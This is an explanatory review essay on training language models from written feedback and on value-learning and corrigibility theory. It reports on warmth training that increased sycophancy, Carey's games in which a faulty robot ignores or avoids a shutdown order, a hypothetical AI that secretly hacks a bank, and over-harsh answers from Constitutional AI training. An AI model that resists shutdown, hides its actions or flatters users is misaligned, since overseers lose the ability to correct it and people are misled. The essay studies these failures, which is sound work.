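# Can a model trained on feedback exceed its own ability to interpret that feedback?

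## What it means to interpret feedback, and what it would mean to exceed that ability

Large language models produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Developers improve them partly through feedback, meaning any message about a model's attempt, such as a correction, a written critique, an error report or a user's annoyed reply. Many training methods reduce these messages to a score. Another family of methods, which grew quickly in 2026, uses the words themselves. Reading a correction shifts the model's predictions towards what it would have written if it had seen the correction first. Training then makes that shift permanent, so the model no longer needs the correction. Nobody has to supply a right answer, but the result depends on how well the model understood the correction. This raises the question of whether a model trained this way can become better than its own understanding,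 or whether it will keep the mistakes it made in interpreting the feedback.

### One correction, step by step

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) give a very small example in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model answered with `range(1, n + 1)`. A Python range stops before its second number, so this gives the numbers from 1 to n, including n. The feedback was "Don't include n." Deleting the "+ 1" fixes the function.

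The first answer was correct on the ordinary reading of the request, since someone who asks for the numbers from 1 to n usually wants n included. The feedback therefore contained information that the model could not have discovered by checking its work, however carefully.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on all the text so far, which includes the prompt (the question and any instructions) and whatever the model has already written. The software picks one token, appends it, and repeats the calculation. Researchers call the effect of the prompt on these probabilities "conditioning on the prompt". Adding "Don't include n" to the prompt changes the probabilities of what follows without changing the model itself, so the effect doesn't carry over to a new conversation without those words.

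Fine-tuning makes lasting changes to a model's behaviour by adjusting its weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine that behaviour, in small steps until some desired text becomes more probable. It can be combined with prompting, as in context distillation, an older technique that *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with the instruction "Always be nice!" One puts the instruction in the prompt, collects the model's answers to many questions, and fine-tunes the model on those answers with the instruction removed, so that it learns to be nice without being told.

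Self-distillation from feedback applies the same idea to a message about a particular attempt. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, define two roles, a student that sees only the question and a self-teacher that also sees context such as the feedback. The same model plays both roles. In the range example, Hübotter and colleagues used the self-teacher to compute how probable each token in the student's existing attempt would have been with "Don't include n" in the prompt, without having it write a new answer. Most of the probabilities hardly changed. The few that fell were at the mistake, where tokens that would leave n out became more probable. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the self-teacher's. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes this as a way to "compile away" the need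 for feedback.

No one tells the model what the feedback means. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) criticizes existing methods for often leaving the interpretation "entirely implicit". If a model took "Don't include n" as an objection to the letter n and renamed the variable, the probabilities would shift just as definitely, and training would make that reading permanent just as readily. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, apply the method to ordinary users' replies. In one example, a model that had to answer yes or no whether water is wet replied "YES, water is wet", and the user complained, "I said YES or NO only." They conclude that the approach works best when the base model can already interpret such replies reliably.

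### Four abilities in one word

"Interpret" here covers finding an error unaided, understanding what the feedback asks and how far it applies, producing the corrected behaviour, and checking that the correction succeeded. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) instead separates verifying an answer, locating the error and correcting it, and Li (2026) uses nearly the same scheme in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*. Both papers deal with reasoning problems, where the question of how far a correction applies rarely comes up, though it comes up constantly with feedback from people.

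Early chat models had trouble finding errors in reasoning. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested whether five models could find the first logical mistake in each of 2,186 step-by-step solutions to tasks such as sorting words alphabetically. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.87% of the time. The models were much better at correcting mistakes when they were told where the mistakes were. Those models are long out of date, so the figure doesn't show what current ones can do. But *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models with high scores on maths word problems still had trouble locating the error in a student's wrong solution, even when they were given the reference solution.

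A model can also be better at correcting its errors than at recognising them. Li gave three models 500 grade-school maths problems and asked them about the ones they had got wrong. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10.1% of its errors, yet it corrected 29.1% of them when told to verify and fix its work. GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 81.5% and corrected 26.8%. A model can apparently correct an answer by solving the problem again, without identifying what was wrong. The study is small and its models are old, so the exact rates matter little.

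People who give feedback often make clear what they want changed, but usually don't say where or for whom the change should apply. Stephan and colleagues use the example "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." They found that a model with such a sentence in its prompt tends to follow it in situations where it is irrelevant, which they call overgeneralisation. Corrections to coding agents (models that edit files and run programs) also vary in scope. In *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), some express general expectations, such as cleaning up temporary files, while others hold only within one project. Other corrections apply only to one person. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, mention a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. That is a good reason to change this user's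 recipe, but not everyone's. When they had a model sort feedback from real conversations, it judged that only 47.9% of the cases should apply to all future users with the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of these judgments.

"Don't include n" has the same gap. It doesn't specify whether it applies to the next function this user asks for, or to other users' functions, and a training method that updates a model's weights has to settle that somehow.

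A model can also have access to a correction and still not follow it. Zhou and colleagues built 19 coding tasks from real cases in which a user had corrected an agent, and removed the user's preference from each task. Six models satisfied 31.6% of the applicable preferences without a reminder, and 55.0% with the full list of rules in the prompt. In some failures, the agent acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in its plan, and then broke the rule.

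A model may understand a rule and still break it, though one could object that breaking the rule shows the model did not really understand it. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) tested something close to this. It gave models a list of stored user preferences and a request to which some of them did not apply. On one benchmark, Gemma-4-31B-it correctly labelled 99% of the inapplicable preferences when asked only which ones to leave out. But it let those same preferences influence the response when asked to write it, with an average leakage score of 9.44 out of 10. Simple classifiers could still read the correct label from the model's internal activity just before it answered, so the knowledge had not disappeared.

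The result does not quite fit a neat distinction between grasping and producing, though. When Jang and colleagues had the models state, before writing a response, whether they would apply a preference, the most common failure was a wrong decision that the response then followed. Merely telling the models that they would have to answer next made them more likely to decide to apply the preference. So whether a model "grasps" when a preference applies depends partly on what else the prompt asks it to do. This matters for self-distillation, which uses the predictions a model makes in the middle of an answer, never the verdict it gives when asked directly.

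Checking a correction is easy when a computer can do it, for example by running the function and looking for n in the output. Most feedback can't be checked this way, and another model often serves as the judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted faults in good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deletes every user instead of only the inactive ones. A model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with feedback and once without. The researchers selected the cases in which only the revision with feedback had removed the fault, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the revisions, the judge chose the repaired answer in 54.6% of cases and otherwise chose the faulty one or declared a tie. When the much smaller Qwen3-8B wrote them, the judge chose the repaired answer in 80.9% of cases. The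 rates on real conversations were lower, at 34% and 54%, but the automatic labels for which of those answers had been repaired agreed poorly with human labels, so the planted faults are better evidence.

The judge could detect these faults when nothing else had changed. Shown an original answer next to its corrupted copy, it preferred the original more than 96% of the time for every type of fault. It made mistakes when the fault appeared among many other revisions, and the researchers found signs that it favoured stylistic improvements.

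### "Be kinder"

All of this gets harder when the correction is about values. Suppose someone shows a model a plan to put their savings into a restaurant. The model replies that the numbers do not add up and that the plan will fail, and the person writes back, "Be kinder." Most people would take this as a request for the same judgement in a gentler form. But the reply would also feel kinder if the model praised the menu, left out the worst problem, or agreed that the plan was sound after all.

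A model might interpret the complaint correctly even though it would never have flagged its first reply as unkind. Another might explain, if asked, that kindness does not require false reassurance, and then give false reassurance in its next answer. A third might write a gentle and honest reply to this person but check later replies in a way that amounts to counting friendly phrases. Each model has one of the four abilities and lacks another, and a single score for kindness would not distinguish them.

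There is experimental evidence that the danger is real. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models on replies from real conversations that GPT-4o had rewritten in a warmer tone. GPT-4o was told to keep the meaning and factual accuracy exactly the same. The trained models' error rate still rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points on questions about general facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, and by 11 points when the user also voiced a mistaken belief. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly held steady, which suggests that the models had not simply become less capable. Three of the models were also trained in the same way on cold, direct rewrites and showed no such consistent decline, so fine-tuning alone is unlikely to explain the errors.

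GPT-4o was both the rewriter in this experiment and one of the five models trained. As the rewriter, it was asked to make existing replies warmer without changing the facts. After training, it made more errors than before. Preserving the facts in an existing reply is easier than writing a new reply that is both warm and correct, and success at the first is weak evidence of success at the second. Measuring only warmth would not have revealed the added errors, since the warmth scores rose as intended.

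The experiment shows that training towards the apparent content of a request like "be kinder" can cause other changes too. It does not show a model misreading the request, because no one gave these models a correction or asked what they took warmth to mean. Ibrahim and colleagues also put the warmth instruction in the prompts of three models, without training them to be warmer, and found similar but smaller and less consistent effects. A self-teacher is a model with extra words in its prompt, so if those words make its answers lean slightly towards agreement, the student learns that too.

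### Three versions of the question

The claim that a model can "exceed its own ability to interpret feedback" is too vague to test because it could mean at least three different things.

Testing whether feedback can lift a model above what it could detect alone requires no training. One gives the same model the same faulty answers, with and without feedback, and compares the repairs. What the comparison shows depends heavily on what the feedback contains. If it spells out the fix, the model may only have to copy it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore wrote their feedback in three strengths: one explains how to repair the fault, one only describes the problem, and one says only that the answer is wrong. The last leaves the model to work out nearly all of what went wrong. Evidence on this question comes from fairly direct experiments, many of them on problems with known answers.

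The standard for comparison is the self-teacher before any training, which is the original model with the feedback in its prompt. To exceed it, the trained student must do better without the feedback than the original model did with it. A student that only matches it has made permanent what it could already do when given the feedback. Much may depend on whether the self-teacher stays frozen at its initial weights or is updated along with the student, because an updated teacher can itself improve. The evidence comes from training runs, largely on programming and science questions scored by test suites or answer keys. Even a student that clearly exceeds the initial self-teacher might have become better at programming without becoming better at understanding corrections. Testing this would require giving it new corrections and seeing how it uses them.

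Training on more feedback may not remove a systematic misreading, which is an error of interpretation that recurs in the same direction. If a model always takes "be kinder" to mean "agree more", each new correction pushes it the same way, whereas errors that sometimes go too far and sometimes not far enough may average out over many corrections. The training signal does not reveal a systematic misreading, because it measures only the distance between student and self-teacher, which can shrink to zero while both share the error. A later complaint that the model has become a flatterer might correct the error if the model interprets that complaint correctly.

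Testing this last possibility requires a standard for the right reading that does not come from the model. "Don't include n" has one, because anyone can run the function and check. For "be kinder", researchers have to build a substitute, such as questions where the warm answer differs from the true one, so the evidence is more indirect.

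## Early theory: learning what people want from signals that may be misread, 2016 to 2019

Researchers in robotics and AI safety studied a mathematical version of this problem before anyone trained language models on written corrections. In their models, the theorist specifies what the person wants, which gives a standard for judging whether the learner has interpreted the person correctly, unlike with feedback such as "be kinder". The learner (usually called the robot, though it can be any program) does not know the goal and infers it from what the person does, such as giving a demonstration, an order or a correction. The field calls this value learning.

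A learner can interpret feedback such as "shorter" only if it has some idea of who says it and when. This idea is its feedback model, a set of assumptions about which feedback a person would give to which behaviour under each goal the learner considers possible. Theorists call the model misspecified when these assumptions are wrong.

### A reward that only one player knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard formulation. Reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that earns the most of a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning works out from someone's behaviour which reward they were pursuing. The cooperative version, CIRL, is a game in which a human and a robot receive identical rewards. The reward at each step depends on the state of the world, both players' actions, and a parameter θ (theta) that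 represents what the human wants. Only the human sees θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and revises those probabilities as it watches the human act. Neither player needs a separate instruction to teach or to learn, because both earn more once the robot knows θ.

The revision follows Bayes' rule. If f is a piece of feedback, then

P(θ | f) = P(f | θ) × P(θ) / P(f)

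Here P(θ) is the learner's belief before the feedback, and P(f | θ) is the feedback model, how probable the learner thinks this feedback would be if the person's goal were θ. P(f) is the same for every θ and only makes the new probabilities add up to one. The rule works out exactly what follows from the feedback model but does not check whether that model is right.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the human and the robot can play as well as possible even if their actions depend only on the state of the world and the robot's current belief about θ. This makes the games much easier to solve. It also means that a misreading that distorts this belief can distort everything the robot does afterward.

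Earlier methods assumed "demonstration by expert", in which the human does the task as well as possible and ignores the robot. But watching someone make coffee efficiently is a poor way to learn how to make it. In one of the paper's examples, the human can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the human and a staple 0.49. An expert would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot with no prior information about the preference would conclude that paperclips are probably worth much more than staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. People therefore have good reason not to act as these methods assume.

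### A learner that gets worse with more feedback

An invented example shows how badly a wrong feedback model can mislead a learner. A person reads a series of drafts and responds to each with either "shorter" or nothing. The learner considers two goals. Under G1, the person wants drafts without padding but with nothing important left out. Under G2, the person wants drafts as short as possible. G1 is the true goal, and people with that goal say "shorter" to 60% of the drafts. The learner's feedback model puts that rate at only 40%, perhaps because the learner underestimates how wordy its drafts are, and puts the rate for people with G2 at 70%.

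With two goals it is convenient to track the log-odds, the natural logarithm of P(G1)/P(G2). Zero means even odds and negative numbers favour G2. Each "shorter" adds ln(0.4/0.7), or about −0.56, and each silence adds ln(0.6/0.3), or about +0.69. Since "shorter" really comes 60% of the time, the average shift per draft is

0.6 × ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.6/0.3) ≈ −0.06

Without rounding, 100 observations add up to about −5.9. A learner that starts from even odds will typically end up assigning the true goal a probability of about 0.3%. If it had known the correct rate of 60%, it would typically have assigned the true goal about 91% after the same observations.

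With little data, the learner can avoid the wrong conclusion by chance. In about 18% of runs, "shorter" comes up rarely enough in the first 100 drafts that the learner still favours G1. After 1,000 drafts, that happens in only about 0.1% of runs, because more data makes such lucky samples rarer without correcting how the learner interprets the feedback.

The true goal, G1, was among the candidates, and the learner gave it a fair starting chance. The learner came to favour G2 because the observed rate of 60% is closer to the 70% it expects under G2 than to the 40% it expects under G1. The feedback model does not have to be perfect, though. If the learner had expected 50% under G1 instead of 40%, each piece of feedback would, on average, have shifted its belief very slightly towards G1, and a great deal of feedback would eventually have favoured G1. The learner could also notice that neither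 40% nor 70% matches the observed rate, but this takes a separate check because Bayes' rule only compares the goals with one another.

### When a learner can do better than its orders

A learner that may misread people can still have reason to interpret them rather than take them at their word. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that carries out every order with one that infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far and acts on those. People in the model are "noisily rational", meaning that they are more likely to give an order the better it is for them, but sometimes give a bad one. The obedient robot acts on every such mistake. The other robot can learn what the person wants more accurately than any single order expresses it, because the mistakes partly cancel when it pools many orders.

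Milli and colleagues compared a robot that obeys a person's orders with one that uses the orders to infer what the person wants. They proved that if the second robot has the right model of the person and infers optimally, it does at least as well as the first at every step, on average. Obedience is optimal only when the person never makes a mistake. The less reliable the person, the more the robot eventually gains by inferring, but the gain takes longer to arrive because the orders are poorer evidence of what the person wants.

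This early result gives fairly strong support to the idea that a learner can exceed its feedback. However, the learner exceeds only the quality of the individual orders. The proof assumes the learner's ability to interpret those orders, so it doesn't show that the learner can exceed that ability.

The researchers then gave the robot wrong models, in simulations where each order picked one of ten actions that differed in ten features. Misjudging how error-prone the person is does not change the actions of a robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate (the preferences under which the observed orders are most probable), because the mistake scales all the estimated preferences by the same factor. It can change the actions of the theoretically optimal robot, which also takes its prior beliefs into account. Irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but did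 no lasting harm. Missing features were worse, because a robot that cannot represent something the person cares about has to explain the orders by the features it does have. It then disobeys more often than it should, and it can do worse than if it had simply obeyed.

Milli and colleagues proposed a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation. It also calculates how often it would have obeyed if each order were the only one it had seen. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always obey in that case. If the robot would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this test helped the robot when features were missing and did no harm when they were not.

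### Reading too much into a correction

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, found reasons to be cautious about richer models of people, in particular models that account for people choosing their feedback in order to teach.

In their opening example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but is unsure about the grass, and a person demonstrates a route along the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a "literal" person, who is simply walking, is equally likely to take either route, while a "pedagogic" person, who is teaching the robot, walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot initially thinks the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. After the demonstration, it gives a two-thirds probability that the grass is forbidden if it assumes the person is literal, and becomes certain of this if it assumes the person is teaching.

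Reading a person's action literally can leave the reader uncertain about their goal, even if the person makes no mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves this for one observed action and two possible goals, when every action that is best under the true goal is also best under the other. How uncertain the reader remains depends on its prior beliefs and on how many actions are tied for best under each goal. Assuming that the person is teaching can remove this limit, if they are in fact teaching.

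A robot can wrongly expect teaching from a person who is acting literally, or wrongly take a teacher's actions literally. Milli and Dragan proved that, in any game with shared payoffs, the first mistake leads to results no better than the second. By definition, a teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would. A literal robot is also, by definition, the best partner for a literal person, so replacing it with a robot that expects teaching cannot improve the result.

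Anyone interpreting a written correction must also choose whether to assume that the user is teaching carefully. If a user answers a long reply with only "shorter", a reader who assumes careful teaching may infer that the content was right, because a careful teacher would have pointed out any error. But a user in a hurry would not have meant to approve the content.

Milli and Dragan tested the idea on data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people recruited online moved through grids of coloured tiles. Each of three colours could be safe or lose them points, which gave eight possible sets of rules. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would study their route and that the learner's points would be added to their bonus. Even with the people who were trying to teach, the literal robot guessed the rules more accurately than the pedagogic one,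 though the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the reason is that the literal model described 30% of the would-be teachers better than the pedagogic model did. Simulating this mixture of people lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot's. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate in that simulation, so real teachers must also have departed from the pedagogic model in ways that the researchers had not identified.

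A more accurate model of people did not solve the problem. When the pedagogic robot used a mixture of the two models, which predicted the participants' moves far better, its guesses about the rules did not improve. Milli and Dragan constructed a small case that explains how this can happen. Two goals give rise to three signals. The first signal occurs only under goal one and the third only under goal two, so nobody could mistake either. The second is ambiguous, and in the data it comes from goal two twice as often as from goal one. One model predicts the signals well overall but treats the ambiguous one as equally likely under both goals. A rival model badly underestimates how often the third signal occurs, which does not matter for inference because that signal is unmistakable anyway, and it correctly links the ambiguous signal more closely to goal two. The first model makes the observed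 signals four times as probable. Yet the rival gives the true goals behind all nine observations a joint probability of 4/27, against 1/8 for the first. (The paper has a different exponent in the rival's figure, but 4/27 is what its tables imply.)

The result matters for language models because their basic training rewards them for predicting what people write. A model could become very good at predicting complaints and still be poor at inferring what the people complaining want.

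### Errors that feedback cannot reach

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines errors that leave a learner with no reason to respond to feedback, whereas all the learners above respond to it, though sometimes in the wrong direction. Earlier work had shown that a robot unsure of the human's goal has an incentive to let people switch it off, because an order to shut down is evidence that its plan is bad. Carey built games in which a programming mistake removes this incentive.

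In the basic game, a safe action yields 1 point and a risky action yields 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action yields either 2 points or −50. In 10% of cases the robot's reward function has a sign error and reads 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever it believes about θ, even when ordered to stop. The −50 result occurs in 5% of games and lowers the average by 2.5 points, more than the 2 points that the best result yields. Hard-wiring the robot to obey the shutdown order brings the average back above zero, to 0.9. But in a version where the robot could avoid the place where it would receive the order, the faulty robot avoided it.

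Carey also described how a robot could pass the trial period and still act wrongly. Suppose the robot's categories merge a better action and a worse one, and whenever it decides on the merged action, it performs the worse one. During the trial, the person repeatedly chooses the better action, which the robot registers only as the merged action and predicts perfectly. It therefore passes, then performs the worse action indefinitely. Similarly, a language model with a single category for gentle honesty and flattery could correctly predict that people want kindness, then flatter them.

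Carey designed the games to produce failures, so they can't be used to estimate how common such errors are. They show that uncertainty protects a learner only against the mistakes it treats as possible. Carey's preferred remedy was a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the system is wrong.

### The basin of attraction

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered a more hopeful view in his 2017 essay "Corrigibility". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes an earlier definition of a corrigible system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Christiano used the word more broadly, for a system that tries to be helpful and to keep its user in control.

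Christiano's argument starts from a system with a slightly distorted picture of what its overseer wants. If the system pursues that picture, the distortion will persist and the system has a reason to resist correction, as can happen in CIRL when the feedback model is wrong. If the system instead aims to do what the overseer wants, including about errors, even an approximate picture is enough to work out that the overseer would prefer it to have a better one. The system would then report its mistakes, accept corrections and help to build successors that understand the overseer better. Systems that start with different distortions would therefore converge on a better understanding of the overseer. Christiano thought that the starting point required little understanding. A system doesn't need a detailed theory of human values to predict that someone who presses the off button wants the machine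 off, or that people do not want it to lie to them.

Christiano wanted to break tasks into small pieces that people could oversee safely. Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, objected in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) that an overseer limited to small pieces would become too literal. A reader with a shallow grasp of the language often doesn't notice ambiguity, and so misreads requests without knowing it. In the comments, Dai gave the example of an AI that is told to make money and secretly hacks a bank, unaware that the user would object. Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence, and that the AI would be incorrigible only if it hid the hack to avoid being corrected. He expected a competent system to avoid the mistake, and thought that even making it would not push the system out of the basin. But he also listed making the system competent enough to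 be in the basin as a separate goal of his plan. The basin argument therefore assumes some ability to interpret people and does not explain where it comes from.

In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Stuart Armstrong doubted that "keeping the user in control" has a clear meaning until one knows what the user values. In his example, an ageing billionaire is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews, and a valet brings him photo albums. Whichever photos the valet puts on top will influence the decision, and what counts as a fair selection depends on which of the billionaire's conflicting wishes should prevail. Christiano replied that the user could test the AI by asking what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it says it wants to change the user's beliefs, the user can tell it to stop. If it lies, it is failing in a much cruder way, and further questions would probably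 expose the lie.

Another commenter described an AI that would pass this test despite having a biased understanding of moral philosophy. The AI is entirely honest, and it explains its arguments so clearly that they convince the user. The user asks questions, finds nothing wrong and adopts the mistaken view. After that, the user has no complaint that would lead the AI to correct its view. Christiano accepted that the basin moves with the user. He wanted an AI that helps people reflect in the way they want, and he did not claim that it would protect them from moral error. This limit on the claim is reasonable, but it leaves out the case in which a misreading changes the person who was supposed to correct it.

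Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, pointed out that the overseer's values may already be distorted, for example by ideology or a taste for advisers who agree. The argument would then need a second basin, around human values. If that basin exists, other approaches to alignment would benefit from it too, which weakens the case for preferring corrigibility. One commenter replied that corrigibility at least avoids locking in a wrong answer. Dai was not convinced, because an overseer who dislikes counterarguments could also lock one in.

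Later critics focused on errors that nobody can see yet. Max Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, accepts that nearly corrigible systems would help people make them more corrigible, but denies that training a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences will automatically make it corrigible. Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake. They will repair every leak they find, and then the process will "run out of fuel", because the remaining faults appear only in a storm at sea. A reader asked why the system could not notice and report such faults as they emerged. Gillen agreed that it might if the change was gradual, but expected many changes to happen too quickly.

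A commenter on Gillen's post disputed Gillen's view that a learner which defers to people only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned enough. The commenter argued that contrary evidence can always reopen the question, and that after about 30 bits of it, roughly a one-in-a-billion coincidence, a good reasoner should look for explanations it had not considered. In the "shorter" example this is possible but slow. The learner comes to expect "shorter" 70% of the time and hears it 60% of the time, so it would need about 900 observations to collect 30 bits against its favoured explanation, relative to one that predicts 60%. It would also have to think of that better explanation.

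### Which misreadings the argument must exclude

The basin argument can hold even after a bad first misreading. Suppose the learner in the example has come to assign only 0.3% probability to the true goal, cuts its drafts drastically, and receives a new complaint, "You left out the main point." If it treats this complaint as three times as likely under G1 as under G2, each complaint adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the log-odds, and six of them outweigh the previous 100 observations. If it treats the complaint as equally likely under both goals, repetition will not help. And if it infers that the main point was hard to find because the draft was still too long, every complaint makes it more confident in G2.

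So the system can misunderstand a correction as long as it understands the objection that follows. This argument assumes that the system does not systematically misread objections. It also assumes that the person will object, which may not happen if the system has persuaded the person or if the fault does not show under present conditions. The argument must also exclude Carey's sign error, in which the faulty robot received the order to stop but the order could not change any of its beliefs.

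Christiano's examples are easy to interpret, because almost any reading of a pressed off button would move a system in the right direction. A criticism such as "You have become a flatterer" is harder, because a system that equates kindness with agreement might agree, apologise warmly and carry on flattering. Only experiments on language models can establish whether training makes such a pattern last.

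## Self-critique and self-revision: the first gains and their limits, 2022 to 2024

The first researchers to train language models on written corrections had to find out whether a model could carry out a correction at all. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) gave models a sentence containing up to ten offensive words and told them to remove up to three specific ones. A model succeeded only if its output matched the target sentence exactly. The largest version of GPT-3, with about 175 billion weights, succeeded 38.5% of the time. A version with about 6.7 billion weights succeeded 8.7% of the time, and two smaller ones about 1%. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, did better than GPT-3 only at the two smallest sizes, where it still succeeded less than 3% of the time.

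The instruction names the words to remove, which leaves almost nothing to interpret, but even the best model failed most of the time. The model size needed to follow such an instruction has since fallen a lot. Qwen3-8B, the model in the "Don't include n" example, is about as big as the GPT-3 version that failed nine times in ten.

Scheurer and colleagues then used the largest models to learn from feedback. InstructGPT summarised 100 Reddit posts, the researchers wrote feedback on each summary, and the model wrote 20 revisions of each. Software chose the revision closest in meaning to the feedback, on the theory that feedback often describes what a better text would contain. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions and tested it, without feedback, on 100 new posts. Human evaluators preferred its summaries to Reddit users' summaries 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model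 fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. Both figures have a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the advantage is uncertain.

The experiment also allows a rough comparison between the trained model and the model that wrote revisions with feedback in its prompt. Evaluators preferred those revisions to human summaries 54% of the time. They preferred the trained model's summaries, written without feedback, to human summaries 51% of the time. This is close to the result for the revisions, with no sign that the trained model surpassed them. The two figures come from different posts and slightly different models, so they can't settle whether it did.

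In a follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), many annotators rather than the researchers wrote the feedback, which made it more diverse. Fine-tuning on 100 samples gave different results than in 2022, and revision without feedback did better. The early evidence that feedback helps therefore depended partly on who wrote the feedback.

### Critique, revise, repeat

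In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had the model write the corrections too. They wanted to train a model to avoid harmful answers without people labelling answers as harmful. Human guidance about harm came from 16 short principles, the "constitution", and a few worked examples.

They started with a model trained only to be helpful. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an invented app, VeryEasyHack. They then gave the model a fixed instruction to identify ways its answer was harmful, unethical or illegal, and it wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. Finally, they instructed it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advised against the hack and warned of legal trouble.

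The researchers ran this cycle four times on each of about 183,000 requests, picking a principle at random each time. They then discarded the critiques and paired the original requests with the revised answers. They used these pairs, along with ordinary helpful answers, to fine-tune a fresh model that had previously learned only to predict text. After training, this model gave the better kind of answer on its first attempt.

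In a further stage, the trained model wrote two answers to a request, and a language model chose the less harmful one according to a principle. A separate preference model learned to predict these choices, and its scores served as the reward for reinforcement learning. Human workers judged the final model more harmless than one trained on human labels of harm.

Bai and colleagues read sample critiques from their model with 52 billion weights and found that it "often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms". The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original responses. Small models did worse when they revised without writing a critique first, but large models did about equally well. Bai and colleagues kept the critique step mainly because it might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

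A revision can be good even when the critique before it is wrong, because the model is separately instructed to remove harmful content. The model could also already recognise that helping with a break-in was harmful, but it had been trained to comply. On this reading, Constitutional AI trained the model to act on a judgement it could already make, which improved its behaviour without requiring a better understanding of harm.

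In the second stage, models trained too hard on the judging model's preferences became too harsh, or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. A model might behave similarly if it had learned to measure kindness by counting friendly phrases. The researchers got better results by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction. When the judging model reasoned before choosing, they also limited its stated probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so that no verdict counted as nearly certain.

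### The answer key in the loop

Self-Refine, a 2023 method, used the same cycle while answering a question, without any training. One model writes an answer, comments on it and rewrites it, several times if necessary. Self-Refine reported gains of 5 to 40 percentage points over direct answers with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, depending on the task, and up to 13 points in programming with a model built for code. The method worked well for tasks such as making a reply in a conversation more engaging. It hardly helped with school maths, where models had trouble spotting their mistakes, unless an outside source showed whether the answer was right.

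*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explained why other researchers had reported large gains in reasoning. The earlier experiments had checked each answer against the answer key, which researchers call an oracle, and stopped the revisions as soon as the answer was right. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with and without the oracle, on maths problems (GSM8K) and common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA).

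| Model and test | First answer | Revision with oracle | One unaided revision | Two unaided revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

When an oracle limits revision to wrong answers, accuracy can't fall, so a gain is little evidence of self-correction. GPT-3.5 initially got 75.8% of the five-option common-sense questions right. On the rest, two random guesses among the four remaining options would find the right answer half the time, raising accuracy to 87.9%. The model's actual revisions raised it to 89.7%.

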